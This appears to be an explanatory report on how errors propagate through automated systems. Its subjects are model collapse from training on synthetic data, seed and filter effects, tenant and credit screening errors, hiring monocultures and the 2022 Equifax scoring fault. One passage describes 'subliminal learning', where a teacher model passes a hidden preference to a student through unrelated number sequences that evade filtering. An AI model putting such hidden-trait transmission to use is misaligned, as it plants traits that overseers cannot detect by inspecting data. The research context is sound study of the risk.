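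By round 10, the loss in the last arrangement had reached 2.91. A model with that loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens each time, compared with 6 at a loss of 1.82. Models trained on the growing collection did better than those trained on the fixed one but still got worse, as the theorem predicts. Larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern.

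The way a model picks its words affected the loss much more when the original stories were gone. The researchers repeated the test with a low *temperature*, which makes a model favour its most likely words. With replacement, the loss rose to 9.85 by round 10. With accumulation, it was 1.75 in round 4, almost the same as in the earlier test.

The small improvement under accumulation may have come from extra training rather than from anything new in the synthetic stories. A larger collection means more training steps, and these models had not finished learning. In a separate test on a fifth of the stories, training the first model for three passes instead of one cut its loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

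Accumulation worked less well with pictures of faces. The test error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph of someone wearing them, but it had mostly stopped generating them without one. This is a serious defect if the next model learns only from this model's output.

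These experiments were short, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. But accumulating data is probably closer to what developers do in practice than replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers who keep enlarging their datasets have little reason to discard the older data.

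### A collapse that came from the random seed

Some fast collapses may have a more mundane cause, a fixed random *seed*. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, using numbers from a generator that starts from a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so researchers often fix it to make an experiment repeatable. Liu and Han (2026) show in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can cause problems in vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

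To pick a word, vLLM assigns a random number to every word in the vocabulary, divides each word's probability by its number, and takes the largest result. If all the requests in a batch use the same seed, they all get the same numbers. If "however" gets a tiny number at the third position, it will appear third in many unrelated texts. The next model learns from these texts that "however" is likely there, and if the seed hasn't changed, the same tiny number makes it even more likely to be picked again.

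Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation and measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When all texts in all generations used the same seed, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It stayed at about 0.95 when the shared seed changed every generation, and above 0.99 when each text had its own seed, even if those seeds were reused in every generation. Variety therefore fell quickly only when the texts shared a seed and that seed was reused across generations. Seven models from five families collapsed with the repeated shared seed, but none did when each text had its own.

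Training on such a batch counts the same evidence many times, as with the two fraud flags that came from one record. The damage also remains after the setting is corrected. After three generations, the phrase that had filled every StableLM-2-1.6B sample still opened 46% of samples when the researchers gave each text its own seed.

Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models that trained on their own text became incoherent within three generations, while the other five drifted slowly, much as theory predicts. The variety score didn't reveal the incoherence because the incoherent text contained many unique phrases.

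The seed can't explain the collapse Shumailov and colleagues observed, because beam search doesn't use random numbers. But Liu and Han found the same seed setting in a published experiment with the much larger Gemma-2-27B, and three-quarters of the texts released from one round were nearly as repetitive as the fault would make them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their stories with vLLM. The speed of collapse in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about another unless the seed settings of both are known.

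### Mixing in rewritten text

Developers usually mix synthetic text with human text instead of running a closed loop. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested such mixtures on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained only once, so the experiments did not test later rounds. To make the synthetic text, the researchers used a language model to rewrite web pages, either in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters from short outlines and keywords.

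Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse than those trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds stayed behind.

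The difference may be due to how much of the content the model supplies. A rewritten page still contains facts and topics that a person chose, and the model mainly changes the wording. When a model writes a new textbook chapter, it supplies nearly everything, so its gaps and mistakes have more influence. Using generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training text.

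The ordinary text was an unfiltered web crawl, so part of the large speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a developer could instead delete. The speed-up over carefully selected human text could be smaller.

### Checking before training

A model may produce good answers without being able to identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues, or characteristic numbers, of matrices (here, five-by-five tables of numbers). Ordinary software can compute eigenvalues exactly, so the researchers could grade every answer. After 200,000 training examples, the model came within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it wrote 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked highest was within 1% for only 19.2%.

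The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original number of examples, produced a worse model than the first. When a program kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also work out how good a checker needs to be in a simpler case, with yes-or-no labels. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, training succeeds if

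(1 − p)φ > pψ

Correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after the check. Suppose 70 of 100 labels are wrong and the checker keeps all 30 correct ones. If it also lets through 40% of the wrong labels, 28 remain, so correct labels are still the majority. At 50%, 35 wrong labels would remain and outnumber the correct ones.

A weaker checker was enough for the eigenvalue task. About 80% of the model's answers were wrong, so by this rule the checker should have needed to reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. In practice, a model trained on 10 million answers began to outperform the first model when the checker rejected a little less than half of them. Errors in the eigenvalues probably go in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas errors in yes-or-no labels all go in the same direction.

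News summaries can't be checked against an exact answer. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing which of these machine-written summaries to train a new model on, and scored the new model's summaries by the share of words they had in common with the human ones. The best method used that same score to select the training data. A model trained on only the top eighth of the machine-written summaries did better than one trained on all the human summaries.

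However, this method needs a human summary of every article, so it doesn't save the work of writing them. The other methods used no human summaries. Surprisingly, Llama-2 was useful for selecting among its own summaries, while Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, selected no better than chance. Llama-2 may have selected examples that were easy for a similar model to learn. It also selected from many articles it had not been trained on, so the selection could add new information even though the same model wrote and judged the summaries.

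Although judges give too much credit to related models, a related judge can still choose useful training examples. To find out whether a judge is suitable for selecting data, a developer therefore has to test it on that task, because ranking judges by how well they write isn't enough.

### Where repeated checking leads

A check that helps in one round might do harm if repeated over many. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar summarising experiment for 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a model about the size of the one that collapsed on Wikipedia text. In each round, they kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without the check, the scores fluctuated around the starting value.

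The unchecked model's stability is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure compares only one summary per article with a human-written one and could miss a loss of variety that perplexity would show. The model also kept receiving real news articles to summarise, which limited how far its output could stray.

Yi and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that repeated checking moves a model towards the checker's own estimate. Suppose the true average height in a population is 170 cm, and a checker accepts only heights between 162 and 182 cm. In each round a model generates heights, the checker removes those outside the range, and the next model's average is the average of the rest. With enough data, the models' average moves towards 172 cm, the middle of the accepted range. A narrower range with the same midpoint moves the average to 172 cm faster.

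If the first model had very few real measurements and estimated the average at 178 cm, this process would greatly improve the estimate, but it would eventually worsen an estimate of 170.5 cm. Early gains therefore don't show that further rounds are safe.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model started with 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on a selection of its own output. Each time, a checker trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic tenth. The model reached 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. Much of this success came from the real images used to train the checker, which the model itself had never seen. With weaker checkers, the improvement stopped early or reversed, and without any checker the images deteriorated badly.

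### Choosing the questions as well as the answers

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) accumulate training data and check new answers. In each round, a model writes new questions, and a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checks and tidies the answers. The next model learns from these and all earlier examples, including the original human ones. The method also tries to find skills the model lacks, has the model write questions about them, and keeps those for which the model is uncertain between several plausible answers.

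After five rounds, each of five models had raised its average score on four reasoning tests by 1.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Training on the original human examples alone accounted for 0.8 to 1.2 points. One model went on for nine rounds and improved in every one, though by less each time.

Two simpler ways of writing questions, with the same checker and the same accumulated data, did worse than the human examples alone in all five models, though they didn't cause a collapse. When the researchers removed the search for weak skills from their own method, Llama-3-8B's average fell to 43.2%, slightly below its 43.45% before any of this training. Accurate answers can therefore protect a model from the worst errors, but the questions still have to be chosen to teach it something.

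The gains are modest, and the loop isn't closed, because gpt-5-mini adds outside knowledge. Any mistakes it makes consistently would also enter the training data every round. In a separate test on wikitext2, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose with each generation of training on its own text, as in the original collapse experiment. Perplexity stayed stable with the new method, which omitted the search for weak skills in this test.

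### What filters leave out

A model can get worse in one area without its average score showing it. Luo and colleagues compared the skills of Llama-3-8B before and after training on accumulated synthetic questions about school mathematics. The model improved at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling. A model asked to write practice questions tends to write about topics it already handles well, so its weak areas get few new examples.

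Filters can create the same imbalance. In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the best tenth of the images of each digit. If they had kept the best tenth overall, digits that are easy to draw would have crowded out the others. Even with this rule, the checker tended to reject unusual versions of a digit because the model drew them less convincingly.

Some text filters depend on a longer chain of models. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a language model graded web pages, a classifier learned to predict the grades, and the classifier then selected the text on which later models train. A small classifier needs far less computation than a large model, which makes it practical to filter an enormous collection. But faults in the original grades can affect which pages the classifier selects. As with retraining on noisy labels, the classifier can average out many random errors, but if the language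 model consistently grades one style of writing too low, the classifier probably will too.

Some toxicity filters have wrongly flagged ordinary features of certain dialects as signs of abuse, and so removed harmless text in those dialects from training data. If 2% of a collection is in one dialect, and a filter wrongly removes 40% of that text but only 5% of everything else, the dialect's share falls to about 1.3%. If a second filter with the same fault then removes text from what remains at the same rates, the share falls to about 0.8%. The loss could compound, since a model trained on little text in a dialect may find it less predictable, and filters that favour predictable text would remove more of it.

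The remedy in the digit experiment was to select within each category, but this requires knowing the categories in advance. Web pages aren't labeled by dialect, and a program that labels them can make mistakes too. Another option is to measure how much of each kind of text a filter removes before using the filtered text, which at least reveals the loss while the original collection still exists.

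### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The errors described so far were in the content of the training data, where a sufficiently good check could find them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with it, which they call *subliminal learning*. Xie and Hu (2026) summarise the experiment in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Cloud and colleagues gave an ordinary language model a preference for owls, either by instruction or by further training. This model, the *teacher*, then generated data unrelated to owls, such as sequences of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, trained on these data and came to prefer owls as well.

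The effect persisted after the researchers filtered the data to remove anything in the wrong format. It also appeared when the teacher generated code or step-by-step reasoning, and in a test with images. But when the teacher and student came from different base models, the student didn't pick up the preference.

This dependence suggests that the effect comes from the way a student learns, which is by adjusting its parameters until its output resembles the teacher's. If both started with identical parameters, the adjustments that reproduce the teacher's slightly unusual numbers are likely to bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways, including its preference for owls. A student with different starting parameters can learn to produce the same numbers through different adjustments. If this explanation is right, the numbers contain no general message about owls that any reader could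 decode, which would explain why inspecting them doesn't help.

Subliminal learning isn't a form of model collapse, because the student may be as capable as before and the trait may be harmless. It also takes only one round of training. Xie and Hu suggest testing whether traits survive several rounds. In practice, a developer might correct a fault in one version of a model while using data that an earlier, faulty version generated. If the two versions share a base model, the fault could return even though every example looks fine. To assess that risk, the developer would need to know which model made the data and what that model was built from, and the data alone may not reveal either.

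### How closely the experiments resemble the web

Synthetic text makes up between a third and all of the training data in these experiments. By round 4 of the accumulation experiment, only a quarter of the stories were original. A real web crawl is hard to place in this range because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to track machine-written text at that scale.

Estimates of how much new web text is machine-written would also overstate its share of a training set that includes older text. If models wrote half of all new text, and a developer combined the new text with an equal amount of older human text, only a quarter of the training set would be synthetic. The synthetic share would be larger for a developer who trained mainly on recent pages, perhaps to keep a model up to date.

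Most of the loops also set harsher conditions than the web does. They add no new human writing after the first round, even though people continue to publish. They usually train a model on its own output, while a web crawl contains text from many models, some of it edited or selected by people. That variety might slow a collapse, though probably by less if different models make similar mistakes.

The web may be worse than the laboratory in other respects. Experimenters know which texts are original and can keep them in every round, but a developer who starts collecting web text today gets human and machine text mixed together. Shumailov and colleagues therefore suggest that companies that gathered web text before language models became common have a "first mover advantage", because newcomers may struggle to collect equally clean text.

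## Measurements of credit, tenant and employment systems in use

Credit files come early in the chain from lender to landlord, and researchers have measured their errors better than those at later steps. The main study is a December 2012 report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces consumer law. In the study, 1,001 people reviewed their files from the three big bureaus with a trained helper, 2,968 reports in all. The FTC chose participants to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. Those who found a possible error that might affect their credit disputed it through the usual legal process. If the bureau then changed the report, the researchers counted the error as confirmed and obtained a new FICO score.

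### From a wrong entry to a worse price

Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the results to a Senate subcommittee. Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something and 206 (21%) got at least one report changed. For 129 people (13%), the correction changed a credit score. About 5% (52 people, according to the law firm Hunton) moved to a better *risk tier*, one of the bands that lenders use to set interest rates, so the errors had probably made their loans more expensive.

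The researchers also followed the same errors through two further steps, and fewer had an effect at each step. Of the 206 people with a confirmed error, 63% saw their score change and 25% moved to a better tier. The earlier argument about cut-offs predicts this kind of drop, since most of the score changes were small. Only about one participant in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

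The count of confirmed errors could be too low or too high. Bureaus may have refused to correct real errors, and in a later FTC survey, 84 of 121 people with an unresolved dispute still believed some of the information was wrong. Bureaus may also have deleted accurate entries they couldn't verify. The study probably missed most errors in people's favour, such as a default missing from the file, because few people would dispute those. Such errors cost lenders money and pass into tenant scores just as easily.

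Counting reports instead of people gives a much lower figure. According to *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, 2.2% of the reports in the FTC study had an error that could change the price of a loan. The National Association of Realtors reported that the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the bureaus, has claimed 98% accuracy, which may rest on a similar count. The two counts suit different downstream systems. If a tenant-screening firm buys one bureau's file, its risk of receiving a serious error is closer to 2% per applicant. A lender that consults all three bureaus' files is more likely to receive one, but it can also notice when the files disagree.

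About 65 reports (2.2% of 2,968) had a serious error, and they seem to have belonged to about 52 people, so at least three-quarters of those people had a serious error in only one of their three files. A large lender's mistake would often reach all three bureaus, so many of these errors may have come from the way the bureaus match records to people, or from firms that report to a single bureau. The evidence is weak, because the same mistake can push one score across a tier boundary and leave another just short of it.

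### Newer and weaker figures

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, still cites the FTC study as the landmark. Most of the more recent figures come from surveys that asked people whether they had found a mistake but didn't check their answers. The table combines American results from Ejaz (2021) and Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) with a British one from Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread*. Consumer Reports and Which? are consumer organisations, and Ejaz presented Consumer Reports' first survey to Congress.

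| Survey | Who took part | Found any error | Found an error about a debt or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2021 | Nearly 6,000 volunteers | 34% | 11% |
| US, 2023 | 2,087 adults, nationally representative | 11% of those who had ever checked | Not given |
| US, 2024 | 3,253 volunteers who had obtained their reports | 44% | 27% |
| UK, 2024 | 4,193 people, nationally representative | 32% of those who had checked in the past five years | Not given |

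In the American surveys, reported error rates seem to depend more on how people were recruited than on the year. The 2024 volunteers were four times as likely to report an error as people in the representative sample a few months earlier. Volunteers may have joined because they already suspected a problem, and they had all looked at a report within the past month, whereas someone in the representative sample might have last looked years ago.

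Consumer Reports' 2021 and 2024 surveys had different samples, so they do not establish that account errors more than doubled between those years. For the later survey, Consumer Reports also recruited through WorkMoney, an organisation that helps people with living costs, and almost 35% of respondents had household incomes below $20,000. Many of the errors reported in both surveys were in names and addresses, which seldom affect a credit score.

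Complaints are an even poorer guide. According to Consumer Reports, complaints to the CFPB about errors in credit reports rose from 165,129 in 2021 to 430,600 in 2023. The National Consumer Law Center says 5 million people complained about the three bureaus in 2025. But the bureaus told ProPublica (2026) that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large number from companies that charge customers to challenge negative entries. The bureaus have an interest in this explanation, but if such companies file more complaints, the total can rise even when the files are no worse.

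### Court records of evictions

Tenant screening also draws on court records. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined more than 3.6 million eviction records from 12 US states. On average, 22% of the records contained ambiguous information about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history.

A false record is already wrong when a screening firm collects it, whereas an ambiguous one leads to an error only if a downstream program misreads it. Suppose a landlord files for eviction over late rent, the tenant pays, and the court never records how the case ended. A program that treats every filing as an eviction would wrongly report that the tenant was evicted. A program that ignores cases with no recorded outcome would avoid this error but miss some real evictions. Two screening firms could therefore have different error rates even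 if they bought identical court data.

The 22% is a share of records, so it can't be compared directly with the FTC's share of people. It also isn't the share of rental applicants with a faulty record, since many applicants have no eviction case and some have several.

When a court corrects or seals a record, the change doesn't necessarily reach companies that have already copied it. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, recommends that states seal eviction records automatically when a landlord files the case, because outside companies frequently copy them from court websites.

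### What screening firms do with the records

Before using a court record, a screening firm has to decide whether it belongs to the applicant. If an eviction record contains little more than a name, and 20 people in the area share that name, a program that matches on names alone would attach the eviction to all 20 and be wrong about 19 of them. The CFPB affirmed in 2021 that matching solely by name is illegal. But when it released its 2022 market report on tenant background checks and a companion report on renters' complaints, it said they had found that people were losing housing because of records about someone else.

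Many firms then combine the records into a score using a secret formula. The CFPB described the information behind these background checks as largely unvalidated and of uncertain predictive value. One reason for doubt is that, by industry estimates, the consumer reporting system has rental payment histories for only 1.7% to 2.3% of US renters. A typical score therefore relies on other debts and court cases to predict whether someone will pay rent.

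The CFPB also warned that tenant scores can hide errors in the data and magnify their effect. A score hides errors because it doesn't show the records behind it. It could magnify an error by counting it twice. For example, a false overdue debt could lower the applicant's credit score and also appear in a separate list of overdue accounts, and the tenant score might deduct points for both.

For the companion report, the CFPB analysed more than 24,000 complaints, more than 16,000 of them about incorrect information, and held focus groups with 44 renters. The market report drew on court cases, academic and industry research, and the agency's own monitoring. This evidence can show that wrong records reach landlords, but not how often, because satisfied renters don't file complaints. It also doesn't measure how much a score adds to the harm.

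CDIA's *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) responds for the industry, arguing that landlords set their own criteria, always have access to the full report and regularly override the initial recommendation. It also argues that screening reports are better than the "gut proxy" judgements they replace. It cites a survey of 157 landlords in which smaller landlords often went by an applicant's appearance or demeanour, and some visited applicants' homes or inspected their children for cleanliness. It also cites research in which landlords responded less favourably to minority applicants when they had less information about them.

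These are good reasons to give landlords a screening report rather than none, but the CFPB's main concern was reports that are wrong. A landlord who chooses the minimum score still doesn't know which scores are based on another person's eviction. Access to the full report is also a limited safeguard. CDIA acknowledges that many landlords don't let front-line staff see it, and in So's experiment, landlords gave the score more weight than the records. CDIA says that some landlords use statistically validated scores. Validation could show that people with low scores default more often on average, but a validated score can still be badly wrong about many individuals.

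CDIA also says that screening firms often never learn what the landlord decided. A firm that doesn't know the decision can't count the applicants who lost an apartment because of its mistakes or find out whether the rejected applicants would have paid their rent.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by extending the FTC's method to tenant screening. They would give a screening firm each participant's credit file from before and after correction, and count how many tenant scores crossed a landlord's minimum. Without such a test, the 2.2% figure can't be assumed to hold for tenant screening, because an error that raises the price of a car loan might not change a landlord's decision, and an error that doesn't affect the loan might still lead a landlord to reject the applicant. Existing studies measure errors in credit files and court records, the two main inputs to tenant scores, but not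 how many errors the scoring adds or cancels out.

### What a bad mark costs elsewhere

Economists have studied the downstream effects by measuring what happens to people while a negative mark remains on their credit file. They can't assign such marks at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which similar people are treated differently because of a rule or an accident.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) compared people in Sweden whose records of default stayed visible for different lengths of time. One additional year of negative information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by $1,000. Credit fell by only a quarter as much as earnings, so the information did more financial damage in the labour market than in the credit market, where it came from. It also pushed more people into self-employment and made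 them less mobile.

In *Bad Credit, No Problem*, Dobbie and colleagues studied bankruptcy flags in the United States and got a different result. The flag stays on a credit report for seven years after a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the person follows a repayment plan, and for ten years after a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which usually cancels debts without one. They compared changes for Chapter 13 filers when their flags were removed with changes over the same period for Chapter 7 filers, who still had theirs.

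Removing the flag substantially raised credit scores, and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. But tax records showed no effect on employment or earnings. The estimate was precise, so noisy data does not explain the lack of an effect.

Dobbie and colleagues conclude that credit reports matter in credit markets because lenders screen applicants mainly with them, but have limited effect on employment. Employers also have interviews, references and work histories. This explanation fits the American result, but Swedish employers presumably have the same kinds of information, so it doesn't explain why the mark reduced employment there.

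The age of the marks may partly explain the difference. Swedish default records expire after three years, so an employer who sees one is seeing a fairly recent problem. By the time a Chapter 13 flag disappears, the person has had seven years to find work despite it, and an employer may care little about such an old flag. Employers in the two countries may also differ in how often they check credit files. Neither result reliably estimates the effect of a new default record in the United States or an old one in Sweden.

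Both studies examined marks that were generally accurate, so they measure the effect of a mark, not how often marks are wrong. But an employer can't tell a false default record from a true one, so a false record would probably do similar damage while it stayed on file. It would also be more wasteful, since it would penalise someone who had never defaulted. Bos and colleagues found signs of a related waste even among people who had defaulted, because the harm seemed to fall on the most creditworthy of them.

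### Files with too little in them

A credit file with too few entries can also mislead, even when every entry is correct. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval.

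Missing information alone can create such a gap. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups have a 4% risk of default and half have a 16% risk, and that a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. In the first group, the files are detailed enough for the score to separate the two halves, so the lender approves the lower-risk half. In the second group, the files contain too little information to do this, so everyone gets the average prediction of 10% and the lender refuses them all, including the half whose risk is 4%. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and no file contains an error that anyone could dispute.

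If a landlord's screening tool uses the score as a feature, the safer people in the second group look like average risks there too.

### Cases that every system gets wrong

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often competing commercial products all fail on the same item. They used records of how systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon performed on 11 standard datasets. For each dataset, the records covered three competing systems on one of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions in faces, or judging whether a text was positive or negative.

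The table shows four of the datasets. The third column is the product of the three error rates, which is the share of items that all three systems would get wrong if their errors were independent.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
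| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In many of the datasets, around half of the best system's errors were on items that the other two also got wrong, so switching products would have helped with only about half of its mistakes.

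Systems can fail on the same items because those items are harder, even if the systems share no technology. Toups and colleagues tested this on faces that ten people had labelled. The systems were more likely to fail together on faces the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly all the labellers read the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the overall pattern, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The companies disclose too little about their systems to show whether common training data or components explain the rest.

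Improvements to one company's system did little to reduce the number of items that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system improved by 2.5 percentage points on the takeaway reviews. It corrected 78 of the reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but made new mistakes on 78 others that the other two were already getting wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't change. Across all the cases in which a system improved, items that both competitors had got wrong made up 27% of the possible improvement but only about 10% of the actual improvement.

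People share errors too. On 656 photographs of skin conditions, two dermatologists' judgements coincided more than those of two diagnostic models. But the models' shared failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin. The rate of shared failure was 8.2 percentage points higher for these patients than expected if the models' errors were independent, and 1.5 points lower than expected for patients with the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

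These systems were commercial products, but the test items came from research datasets. Few customers would try all three products on the same recording, so the percentages don't measure how often people had no working option. Job applications come closer to that situation, because many applicants try several employers.

### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that are supposed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers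 treat a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". Employers usually reject such applicants without a person considering them, though the data don't include employers' final decisions.

Of the people who applied for four jobs through pymetrics, the models rejected 10% for all four, and of those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If each model had rejected half its applicants independently of the others, these figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. Few people applied for ten jobs, and the average applicant made 1.24 applications.

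One reason for the excess is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications. If someone plays badly because of a poor connection or an interruption, every model that screens them during that time gets the same misleading features, so even completely different models would share the error. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two employers with the same model could get exactly the same score from both.

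Applicants also differ in ability, which alone would make some people fail repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the vendor matters by comparing their data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer turned down closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

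This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race and age. With few differences in quality to detect, even excellent employers would have little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants to pymetrics differed in many ways, so even 156 separate vendors would probably have agreed to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

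However, the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers chose jobs at random from those that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Passing a model's screen meant only that a recruiter might look at the application.

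The same data show that an audit of a vendor as a whole can miss problems in its individual models. US regulators generally look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. In 10.6% of jobs, however, the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant. Those jobs received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. The results cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

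### Rejected by every model, or left without a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question how much harm such figures represent. They argue that passing a screen has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. As in the earlier simulation of 30 firms hiring one person each, a shared algorithm can change who misses out but not how many do. Even with separate algorithms, a candidate could come second on every employer's list and still not get a job, if each list had a different person at the top.

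They also do not think a shared algorithm is necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. If it has an extreme bias against one group, everyone in that group may be left without work, whereas separate algorithms with different biases might each favour someone. But separate algorithms can also exclude a whole group by chance, even when none has an extreme bias. A single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because the results come directly from one ranking.

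The argument about numbers applies best where places are limited and someone always fills them, as with many jobs and apartments. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would give more people a job. Lending can work in a similar way, because a lender that refuses one applicant doesn't have to lend the money to another. If several lenders use the same fixed minimum and the same faulty score, the error can reduce the number of people who get any loan.

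## Case reports: errors followed from one system to the next

For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, sent faulty scores to many American lenders. This is the best-documented case of an error passing from one automated system to others, because Equifax later recalculated the scores, and regulators and courts put the dates and many of the numbers on record.

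### A date that stopped moving

Equifax calculated some of its scores on a system called the Online Model Server, which it was about to replace. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company, a code change on 17 March 2022 caused certain scoring models to use a fixed date instead of the current one.

According to an industry source cited in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), the affected features included the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit inquiries (records that a firm checked the person's credit) in the past month. Suppose the program's date had stuck at 1 March and someone applied for a loan on 1 April. Their oldest account would look a month too young. An inquiry from 10 February, by then seven weeks old, would still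 count as recent, while one from 20 March would be later than the program's date and might not count. The fault could therefore lower one person's score and raise another's.

The entries in the credit reports stayed correct, so borrowers who checked their reports would have found nothing to dispute. A study like the FTC's, which starts with people reading their own reports, would have missed the error.

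### From the score to the loan

The share of wrong scores varied from lender to lender. The same industry source, citing figures from Equifax, said about 88% of the mortgage scores from this server were unaffected. Fewer than 9% changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. The Washington Times (2022), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that 18% of one bank's applicants had incorrect scores, with an average change of 8 points. At one car lender the share was 10%, and several thousand people's scores changed by 25 points or more. Lenders use different scoring models, and some models probably depend more on dates than others.

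A lender that bought only Equifax's score received the whole error, but mortgage lenders had some protection because they usually use the middle of three bureaus' scores. Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 700 from Equifax and 690 and 710 from the other two. If the Equifax score falls to 680, the middle score falls only from 700 to 690. If Equifax's score was already the lowest of the three, a further fall doesn't change the middle score.

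Some people were offered the wrong interest rate, and others were rejected because their scores were wrongly low. The scores also went to insurers, which use them to set premiums. Nydia Jenkins sued Equifax on 3 August 2022. She said a lender had preapproved her for a car loan in January, then refused her after Equifax reported a 130-point drop in her score, according to Daily Kos' *Equifax accused of misreporting credit scores*. This is an allegation, and a shift of that size would have been very unusual.

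### Five days to notice, two months to tell

Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the code change. It partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, but lenders did not hear about it until around 20 May. The company made a public statement on 2 August, the day the Wall Street Journal published its story.

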